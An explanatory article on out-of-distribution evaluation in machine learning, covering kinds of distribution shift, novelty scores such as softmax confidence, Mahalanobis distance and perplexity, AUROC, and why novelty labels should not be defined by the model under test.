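# Measuring novelty in machine-learning evaluation: out-of-distribution benchmarks and label-shift protocols

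## Distribution shift, new classes and internal signals

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on held-out examples from the same collection that supplied its training data. In use, the model also receives other kinds of input, such as a photograph from an unfamiliar camera or a case of a disease that no doctor had seen when the hospital compiled its records. Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation tests how the model handles such inputs. An evaluator picks inputs that differ from the training data in some stated respect and measures the model's performance on them. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding which inputs count as new.

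*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives two examples of why detection matters in practice. A food classifier that receives selfies should reject them rather than label them as dishes. More seriously, a self-driving car should hand control to a human when it meets an object absent from its training data.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose that developers train one on photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, so that it can only output "cat" or "dog". This is the model under test, and photographs like those in its training set are its in-distribution, or familiar, data. Later inputs could differ from this data in three ways. They could include a cartoon of a cat, come from a street where ten dogs pass for every cat, or show an aeroplane.

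### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, here a picture, and y for its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each picture turning up with each label, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of pictures, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given picture. P(y) gives the class proportions, and P(x|y) is the distribution of pictures within a class. A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between training and test. The named kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

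The cartoon is a case of **covariate shift** ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature). P(x) changes because the training set had no cartoons, but P(y|x) does not, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses this example, with photographs for training and cartoons for testing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Because P(y|x) describes the correct labels, it can stay fixed while the model's own outputs go badly wrong.

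The street is a case of **label shift**. P(y) changes, from one dog per cat to ten, while P(x|y) stays the same, because the dogs and cats still look like those in the training set. P(y|x) changes too. The new probability of a label is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the class's new proportion to its old proportion, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses this ratio to update a classifier's outputs. If a blurred picture had a 90% chance of being a cat under the training proportions, the odds of cat to dog on the street are 9 to 10, so the animal is now slightly more likely to be a dog.

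A sharp photograph that could only show a cat has probability 1 of being a cat both before and after the shift. If every picture were that clear, P(y|x) would not change, and the street would also satisfy the definition of covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out this overlap for labels that the input fully determines. The overlap may explain why the University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* classify a change from 50% dogs to 90% dogs as covariate shift.

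The aeroplane is an example of **semantic shift**, in which a class absent from training appears at test time. P(y = aeroplane) was zero and is now positive. Evaluators grade new classes by how similar they are to the known ones. For this model, a fox would be near-OOD and the aeroplane far-OOD, and the fox is usually harder to detect.

Test sets often mix semantic and covariate shift. A common test uses pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, as the new inputs for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, observe that both shifts occur in this test. A good result alone therefore does not show which shift the detector responded to.

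### A clash over "label shift"

The literature uses "label shift" both for a change in the frequency of known classes and for the appearance of new ones. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift" to mean new classes. Hodge and colleagues use both senses in one passage, illustrating label shift with the arrival of a new class and then defining it by a formula in which p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), first define it as a change in the label distribution and soon afterwards apply it to inputs whose labels do not overlap with those in the training set.

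The term "semantic shift" is not much clearer, because papers define it differently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as any difference in P(Y) between training and test, which also covers the street example. Wang and colleagues give a formula in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same. Most authors call that concept shift, a change in what the labels mean, as when the word for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States.

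The confusion is understandable because a new class changes P(y). Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) cover both cases with one definition in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*. The proportions of the k known classes may change, and a class numbered k + 1 that had probability zero in training may appear, but the distribution of inputs within each known class must stay the same. If the new class also has probability zero at test time, the definition reduces to ordinary label shift.

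The distinction matters because the standard tools for label shift assume that no new class arrives. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new class proportions from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data. They require every class in the test data to occur in the training data, because otherwise the ratio of new to old proportion has a zero denominator. Suppose that 100 test pictures show 60 dogs, 20 cats and 20 aeroplanes, and that a classifier trained only on dogs and cats gets every animal right but labels 15 of the aeroplanes as dogs and 5 as cats. The estimate is then 75% dogs and 25% cats, with no sign that a fifth of the pictures show aeroplanes.

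From here on, label shift means a change in the proportions of known classes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues used the term this way, and recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still do. A new class counts as semantic shift, even where it has another name in the paper under discussion.

### Generalization and detection

An evaluator can use the cartoon cat to test either generalization, meaning whether the model still outputs "cat", or detection, meaning whether the model or a program attached to it flags the picture as unlike the training data. Valdenegro-Toro insists that the two "are not the same problem", and success at one can interfere with the other. A model that has learned to disregard drawing style will label the cartoon correctly, but its internal state will hold little trace of the style for a detector to pick up. Wang and colleagues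 describe this as a tension between being robust to covariate shift and being able to detect it.

Neither "cat" nor "dog" is a correct label for the aeroplane, so it can test only detection. This explains the usual practice, described by Yang and colleagues, of using covariate shift to test generalization and semantic shift to test detection. But Valdenegro-Toro also counts cats and dogs as out of distribution if they look very different from those in the training set, such as breeds missing from it. Whether flagging the cartoon cat counts as a success or a false alarm therefore depends on what the evaluator declared beforehand.

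The street fits neither question neatly. Each picture taken there is of a familiar kind, so a detector that looks at one picture at a time has nothing to flag. The change is visible only in a batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that labels about 0.1% of chest X-rays positive for months, then 5% in January. They prove that, under their assumptions, the mix of predicted labels changes if and only if the true class proportions do, so label shift can be detected without new labels.

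### Signals computed from the model

A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score often comes from an internal signal, a quantity computed from the model under test. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) sort most detectors by what they use to compute the score: the model's outputs, its internal features, or the likelihood of the input under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data.

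*Highest softmax probability.* The softmax, the last step of a typical classifier, turns raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest of these numbers as a detection score, with a low value suggesting a new input. The cat-and-dog model's two probabilities must sum to one even when the input is an aeroplane, so the lowest score it can give is 0.5.

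*Mahalanobis distance.* Inside a neural network each input becomes a list of numbers, its feature vector z. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) scores an input by its distance to the closest known class in this feature space, and *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) summarises the recipe: fit one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each known class, with a mean μ for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all of them, then measure how far the test input lies from each. The familiar data used for this fitting are the detector's fit set. The novelty score is

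min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix in the middle rescales distance by the spread of the familiar data. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction where the familiar features have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4.

*Likelihood and perplexity.* A generative model assigns each input a probability or a density, and the negative logarithm of that number can serve as the novelty score. For language models the usual version is perplexity. Given a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) u₁ to u_N, it is

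exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one eighth, the text's perplexity is 8, which is equivalent to having eight equally likely continuations at each step. Perplexity is high for text that the model predicts poorly.

### Labels that come from outside

All of these signals depend on the model, so the same aeroplane may get a different score after retraining. Under an external definition, the evaluator decides which inputs are new from class labels, dates, sources or records of the training data, regardless of how the model reacts. Yang and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which each test sample is labelled normal or abnormal before any detector is run. They add that "normal" should be clearly defined in advance and should reflect the real task. For a detector of things that are not hotdogs, French and American hotdogs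 both count as normal, even if a network represents them differently.

The two approaches can disagree about the same input. Hodge and colleagues consider a traffic-sign reader for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is new by the external standard because it lies outside the conditions that the car's makers declared. A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but with only a handful of training images, the model may never have learned it and may treat it as new. An evaluator working from the declared conditions would record the model's trouble with the rare sign as a failure on familiar data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also cautions that in "label-defined OOD", inputs that are new by label need not look any different from familiar ones.

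Researchers sometimes use an internal signal because they have no record of a model's training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity to estimate how far various rewordings move a statement from a language model's training data, since developers seldom publish those data. They tested this proxy on OLMo, a family of models with an open training corpus called Dolma, by counting how often the short word sequences in each statement occur there. Perplexity and the counts were highly correlated. This is decent support for using perplexity in that study, but the test required an open training corpus, which most language models lack.

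### AUROC

The most common summary of a detector's scores on labelled inputs is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. One can compute it by counting pairs of one new and one familiar input. Suppose that two new inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three familiar scores, and the 0.6 is higher than 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and a detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

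AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which describes a second way to compute the same number. The curve plots the share of new inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold is lowered, and the AUROC is the area beneath it. Because the curve covers every threshold, the AUROC does not depend on choosing one. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change it. A user who has to pick a threshold may get worse results than 0.83 suggests. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector in the example catches one new input, misses the other and raises one false alarm.

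Published AUROC values vary a good deal with the choice of new inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and treated posts on the other five as new. The highest softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.75, which means it put a quarter of the pairs of new and familiar posts in the wrong order. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares perplexity with Mahalanobis distance on Pythia-160M, a small language model, counting text from its training collection, the Pile, as familiar and text from five other sources as new. Perplexity did better on average, at 0.78 against 0.68. Both signals were close to perfect on Twitter posts. On posts from the forum 4chan, perplexity scored 0.65 and Mahalanobis distance 0.35, which is well below chance and means that the distance usually ranked the familiar text as newer.

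## Why the model under test must not define novelty

To compute an AUROC, an evaluator must already know which inputs are new, and must not use the scores of the model under test to decide this. Outside records that settle the question, such as class labels, are often missing or expensive to compile. The model's scores are always available, so an evaluator may be tempted to call an input new when the model gives it a high novelty score.

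### The circularity argument

Suppose the novelty score for the earlier cat-and-dog classifier is one minus its highest softmax probability. An evaluator shows it ten pictures, five of them from new classes. Of these five, two aeroplanes score 0.45 and 0.40, and three foxes score 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. Of the five familiar pictures, a blurred cat scores 0.35, and four clear cats and dogs score 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. There are 25 pairs of one new and one familiar picture, and the new picture scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.68.

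Now suppose the evaluator has no class labels and defines "new" as a score above 0.2. The new group then consists of the two aeroplanes, one fox and the blurred cat. Every picture in this group has a higher score than every picture outside it, because the evaluator used the scores to form the groups. The AUROC is therefore 1, as it would be for any set of scores and any threshold that splits them, so it gives no information about the classifier.

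The two foxes with low scores are the classifier's worst errors, but this test puts them in the familiar group and counts them as pictures that the detector correctly let through. The more foxes a classifier mistakes for ordinary cats and dogs, the fewer foxes remain in the new group.

The definition also makes comparisons between detectors unfair. A rival detector might rank all five new pictures above all five familiar ones. Its AUROC would be 1 under the class labels but at most 0.92 under the score-based labels, because it ranks the blurred cat below the two missed foxes and so gets two of the 24 pairs wrong. The flawed detector whose score set the labels would get 1, because the test now measures agreement with that score. Other detectors that correlate with the score also get an unearned advantage, though a smaller one.

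### A retracted correlation

This circularity is usually harder to see in published work. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), which is mainly about a leak in a document benchmark, retracts a circular finding from an earlier version.

The finding concerned a "detection gap". For each pairing of a familiar dataset with a new one, Balachandran trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both to measure how well the two could be told apart. The gap is this classifier's AUROC minus the best AUROC among three detectors fitted only to familiar data. The earlier version reported that, over nine pairings, the gap grows as the new data come closer to the familiar data, with a correlation of −0.79.

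The measure of closeness was the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, with a lower value taken to mean nearer data. But Mahalanobis distance was also one of the three detectors, and it was the best of them in eight of the nine pairings. In those eight,

gap = AUROC of the labelled classifier − AUROC of Mahalanobis distance

and the correlation compared this difference with its own last term. The labelled classifier varied little, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00 throughout. Had it scored the same everywhere, and had Mahalanobis distance always been the best detector, the correlation would have been exactly −1 on any data at all.

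| Familiar data → new data | Mahalanobis AUROC (circular axis) | Detection gap | Squared MMD (independent axis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → newsgroup posts | 0.927 | 0.067 | 0.560 |
| Film reviews → news articles | 0.940 | 0.033 | 0.400 |
| Film reviews → sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.898 | 0.015 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs → house numbers | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.171 |
| Scanned documents → advertisements | 0.970 | 0.023 | 0.262 |
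| Scanned documents → memos | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Scanned documents → résumés | 0.880 | 0.104 | 0.176 |
| Scanned documents → scientific papers | 0.862 | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| Scanned documents → forms | 0.914 | 0.053 | 0.118 |
| **Correlation with the gap** | **−0.787** | | **−0.035** |

Balachandran then remeasured closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two sets of inputs have the same distribution of features and grows as they differ. This measure still relies on a neural network for its features, but none of the detectors used that network. With MMD, the correlation fell to −0.035. Nine pairings drawn from text, photographs and scanned documents are too few and too mixed to prove that closeness has no effect on the gap, but they show that the original evidence for an effect came from the choice of measure.

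### Likelihood and house numbers

Researchers have known since 2018 that a generative model's likelihood does not track novelty closely. If a model's internal signal did track novelty closely, labels taken from the model would match labels taken from outside it, and the circularity would do no harm.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood the model assigned to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure therefore means a likelier image. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and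 the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other kinds of generative model ranked the datasets in the same order. Glow also showed this reversal when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833). The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 as likelier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports the same reversal in a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) report an AUROC below 0.10 for models like Glow on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

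Part of the explanation is an identity that they take from earlier work. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of new images and p the model. Then

(average log p over P) − (average log p over Q) = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, roughly how varied a distribution is, and KL measures how badly p fits a distribution, with zero for a perfect fit. Likelihood separates the two sets in the expected direction only if the left side is positive. Training drives KL(P‖p) towards zero but does not affect H(Q) − H(P). If the new images are much plainer than the familiar ones, that difference is strongly negative and can outweigh the other terms. Consistent with this, *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that images of a single uniform colour get the highest likelihoods.

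Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number pictures. As the noise grew, the AUROC climbed from near zero to near 1, even though house numbers were equally absent from the training data throughout. Their remedy adds more noise to a test image the less it resembles the familiar ones, with resemblance measured using a separate network pretrained on other photographs. The method works about as well when the generative model receives only the noise, so the information about novelty must be coming from the separate network.

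Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) also blames the simplicity of the new images, but measures simplicity by the number of directions in which the images vary. It criticizes rival explanations for relying on an assumed overlap between photographs of animals and of house numbers. An evaluator need not settle this, because under any of these explanations, labels based on Glow's likelihood would class house numbers as more familiar than Glow's training photographs.

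### What a classifier's signals measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's softmax confidence reflects how strongly the model favors one known label over the others, and that feature distance reflects how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

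A small image network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes by their fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. Training did not reward it for learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. An evaluator who defined novelty by this distance would have recorded most of the dogs as familiar.

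Models are also often unsure about inputs that are not novel. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are unsure about these photographs, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores separated only these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

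More data does not remove the problem. Some detectors estimate how much a model's predictions would vary among the parameter settings that fit the training data. This variation shrinks as the familiar data grow, whether or not new classes exist, and in an experiment by Li and colleagues detection got worse as it shrank. Detection improved slowly as models got larger. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new classes, using features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% on a difficult set of new classes.

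A better model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting new data. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers, where the familiar ones follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each number by its density under the correct familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far below zero makes it fit the familiar data badly, but the AUROC rises to about 0.92 because the model now ranks larger numbers as more novel.

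These signals can still be useful as detectors. In Balachandran's table, Mahalanobis distance separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers almost perfectly. Its errors are concentrated among near-OOD inputs such as the dogs, so a definition of novelty based on it would fail mostly on the inputs that make a test demanding. A detector's name doesn't establish that it measures novelty either. The Vendi Novelty Score (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*) measures how much an input adds to the diversity of the familiar data in a network's feature space. It may detect new inputs well, but as with any other internal signal, checking whether it does requires labels from another source.

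### Density depends on the scale

Some papers define novelty using the true density of the familiar data, which a perfect model would match exactly. *AP-OOD*, for instance, counts an input as out of distribution if its density under the familiar distribution is below a threshold. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this definition depends on how the input is represented.

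Let the familiar inputs be numbers x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so with a threshold of 1 the evaluator calls 0.2 new and 0.9 familiar. A second evaluator records the same inputs on another scale, v = x⁴. No information is lost, because each v corresponds to exactly one x. To convert a density, one divides by the rate at which the new scale stretches the old one, which here is 4x³:

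density of v = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²) = 1 / (2√v)

| Input | Density on the x scale | Density on the v scale |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 (v = 0.0016) | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| x = 0.9 (v = 0.6561) | 1.8 | 0.62 |

With the same threshold, the second evaluator calls 0.9 new and 0.2 familiar. A third evaluator, who records x², finds a density of exactly 1 everywhere, so no input stands out. The three disagree even though they all know the true distribution perfectly.

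Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version: under mild conditions, for almost any ranking of inputs, some reversible change of scale makes the densities follow that ranking. They propose as a principle that, given unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not depend on such a change, because the verdict is about the thing recorded. They argue that even pixel values, which might seem a natural scale for images, already reflect arbitrary choices about sensors, processing and downsampling. The argument applies most directly to continuous inputs. A text's probability is not a density and does not change when its tokens are renamed, though they note that how a text is cut into tokens is a comparable arbitrary choice.

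Comparing two densities removes the dependence on scale. Suppose the evaluator declares that new inputs are spread evenly over x, with density 1. The ratio of familiar to new density is then 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. Converting to the v scale divides both densities by 4x³, so the ratios stay the same. But the evaluator has to specify how new inputs are distributed, which no model of the familiar data can supply. A label such as "fox" or "photographed after March" also stays the same under any change of scale, because it describes the animal or the date, not the numbers in the file.

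### Test sets filtered by a model's errors

Models often influence a test without defining it outright. Benchmark builders who want harder questions may run a model on candidate questions and discard the ones it answers correctly. An evaluator looking for unfamiliar inputs could do the same, keeping the inputs the model gets wrong and treating them as "new".

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how this affects comparisons. They used 18 language models in turn as the filter on four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two of multiple-choice common-sense questions. For each filter, they used a lightly trained copy of the model to turn each question into features. They then trained many simple classifiers on those features, using random parts of the training data, and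 removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this until few easy training examples were left to remove. They trained the models they were ranking separately from the copies used for filtering.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, with chance at about 33%. The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter. Some of this is noise, since a few questions can decide the ranking when all the scores are close to chance. But when each model was tested on questions filtered by its own pretrained base, all but the very weakest fell several places and none rose, whereas noise would have moved some up.

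Many newer benchmarks use a panel of models instead of one. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows why being on the panel cannot help a model's score. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question when fewer than half of four models solve it. If exactly one of the first three models solves a question, the benchmark keeps it when the fourth model gets it wrong and drops it when the fourth model gets it right.

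The size of the penalty depends on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that a member lost 4.07 percentage points on a panel of eight and 0.39 on a panel of 96. Scoring members on new answers, given to reworded prompts and not used in the filtering, removed only about two thirds of the penalty. When four of eight panel members came from one model family, other models from that family also scored 0.66 points lower than on a test filtered by a more varied panel.

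A similar pattern appears in MMLU-Pro, a released benchmark that excluded questions more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Five of the eight scored 1.68 points lower on the remaining questions than comparable models that had no role in the filtering. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained about one. Four of the eight models were from the Llama-2 family, and in all 36 cases where Li could establish that two models had swapped places, the one that fell behind was a Llama-2 descendant. People also reviewed the questions after the filtering, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

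These benchmarks were built to be difficult rather than novel, but an evaluator who selects new inputs by a model's errors would introduce the same bias. A model from another family would look better at handling novelty merely because it makes errors on different inputs. Enlarging the panel reduces each member's own influence, but in Li's experiments it did not reduce the share that came from related models.

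### A separate model as referee

Class labels are also an imperfect measure of novelty. A large image collection has separate labels for "African bush elephant" and "African elephant", so a test built from labels alone could count the first as new to a model trained on the second. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead grade how new an image is, using a separate model they call a "referee". This model is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

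To build the IS-OOD benchmark, researchers split CLIP's features into a content half and a style half, then measured how far each test image lies from its near neighbours in ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. They sorted more than 11 million images into 64 groups, using eight levels of content distance and eight of style distance. The split between content and style is good but imperfect, since CLIP could still name the object in a picture 7% of the time from the style half alone, compared with 67% from the content half and about 0.1% by chance.

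This avoids direct circularity because the classifier under test, trained on ImageNet-1K, does not affect which group an image is in, and every detector is tested on the same groups. Long and colleagues contrast this with an earlier benchmark that graded images by how hard they were for trained classifiers to detect. They object that those classifiers learned only from the training set and so cannot be relied on to assess other images. They assume that CLIP learned from enough data to assess all the images in the benchmark, but this is not documented.

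Because the benchmark defines novelty with CLIP's features, it can miss novelty that CLIP does not capture, and the results show how this can affect detectors' scores. Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) between the lowest and highest levels of content shift, but GradNorm and RankFeat hardly changed. These two may be insensitive to content. Long and colleagues suggest instead that they respond to low-level features that CLIP does not capture, in which case they may be detecting a kind of novelty that the benchmark cannot measure. The benchmark alone cannot show which explanation is right. AUROC rose most with content shift for KNN, which scores an image by its distance to its near neighbours in the training set. The benchmark measures content shift the same way, but with CLIP's features, and this may account for some of KNN's lead.

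The danger is greater when the referee resembles the model under test. Two networks trained on similar web data may both overlook the difference between two species of fox, and the test would then grade the unfamiliar species as familiar for a model that confuses them. If the model under test is also built on CLIP, it is largely defining novelty for itself again. An evaluator can look for this problem by grading the images again with an unrelated network and having people check a sample of the images on which the two referees disagree.

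### A test of independence

An evaluator can check a proposed definition of novelty by asking whether the novelty labels would change if someone replaced the model under test but kept the declared training data the same. If they would, the test depends partly on the model being tested.

Novelty labels should depend on the training data but not on the model under test. Valdenegro-Toro writes that the training set "defines what is out of distribution". A fox is new to any model trained only on cats and dogs, and stops being new once foxes join the declared training set. Replacing one cat-and-dog network with another doesn't change whether the fox is new. Labels based on softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance or the model's errors would change with the network, so they fail this requirement. Some researchers accept that such labels change and argue that novelty should depend on the model,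 but they then need a different account of what their test measures.

If it is unclear whether the novelty labels depend on the model under test, the evaluator can train a second model on the same data from a different random start, rerun the labelling procedure and count the inputs whose label has changed. Using a second model of a different design is a stricter check, because two models of the same design may make the same mistakes, such as confusing dogs with cats.

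Applying the question to filtered benchmarks and referees takes some care. A published benchmark's list of questions is fixed, so the evaluator has to ask whether the procedure that produced the list would have kept different questions if another model had been on the panel. When the referee is a model such as CLIP, replacing the model under test with an unrelated classifier does not change the labels, so the definition passes. It fails for a model that shares CLIP's weights, because replacing that model by the same procedure would also mean replacing the referee.

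## Choosing between novelty and model error as the target

Labels based on a model's errors change with the model, so they fail the requirement above. Many safety researchers nonetheless think a detector should look for errors. A landing system endangers an aircraft when it misplaces the runway, whether or not the picture of the runway was new. On this view, the positive cases in a test (the inputs a detector should flag) should be the ones the model gets wrong.

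In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel described detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as "two related problems" and used the highest softmax probability for both. Many later papers tested only for novelty.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for errors as the target. They study runtime monitors, which are detectors that run alongside a model and reject its unsafe outputs. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

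scope of f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A network's scope is the set of inputs x for which it gives the correct answer, Ω(x). In out-of-model-scope detection, a perfect monitor accepts every input in the scope and rejects all others. A network with different weights will probably get different inputs right, so it has a different scope and needs a different monitor.

Guérin and colleagues regard novelty as only a proxy for error. Engineers look for new inputs because models tend to fail on them, but a model can also get a new input right, and then a novelty alarm discards a correct answer. Even a perfect novelty detector will miss the errors a model makes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues see no need for the proxy, because anyone with labelled test data can run the model and count its errors directly.

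They also object that the boundary of "in-distribution" is subjective. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% at the lowest level to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. It is not clear at which level the photographs become out-of-distribution. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the example of a runway picture with an eagle in one corner. If no training picture contained an eagle, this one could not have come from the training distribution, yet a model that estimates the aircraft's position should still handle it well.

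The objection is strongest against covariate shift. Guérin and colleagues concede that new classes are better defined, since a dinosaur is clearly not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The external approach requires researchers to declare a boundary in advance. That boundary is still a choice, but declaring it lets other people repeat the test and dispute the choice.

### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

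Guérin and colleagues tested how well novelty serves as a proxy for model error. They paired each of three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) with nine sets of OOD inputs. Three of the nine contained new classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. They tested the resulting 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

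They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels to flag every OOD input. They then measured its recall (the share of the model's errors that it flagged) and its precision (the share of flagged inputs that were errors). In the 18 new-class scenarios, precision was always 1, because a model cannot correctly classify an input from a class it has no label for. Median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these scenarios the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for the altered images and the attacks, and precision also fell because the models classified many of those images correctly.

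The recall figure depends heavily on how many new inputs the test contains. For new classes,

recall = new inputs / (new inputs + errors on familiar inputs)

With equal numbers of new and familiar inputs, a recall of 0.93 corresponds to a model that errs on about 7.5% of familiar inputs. If the same model received only one new input for every hundred familiar ones, recall would be about 0.12. A novelty detector may therefore miss a much larger share of errors in ordinary use than on these benchmarks.

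The second part of the experiment compared six real monitors. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use the network's features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of familiar inputs and flags anything outside them. The other four use either the highest softmax probability or an "energy" score computed from the raw class scores, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually large values inside the network before the score is computed. Guérin and colleagues compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once with novelty as the target and once with model errors. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another over many datasets.

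Outside-the-Box had the highest recall when the target was model errors, but not when it was novelty. ReAct's benefit was also clearest when the target was errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the best monitor for novelty is not always the best for errors, but they did not count how often the two differ. For each monitor that needs a threshold, they used the threshold with the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), whereas a user would have to choose one without seeing the test labels.

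The target also affects which data should go into the fit set. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are familiar, so they belong in a novelty detector's fit set, but an error monitor should not learn to treat them as safe. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68.

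### Misclassified familiar images

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, reach a similar position by asking what people want from a detector. They argue that a detector should reject an input when the model's answer differs from what a person would expect, and accept it otherwise. They use the dataset's human-made labels as those expectations, so in practice their target is the same as model scope.

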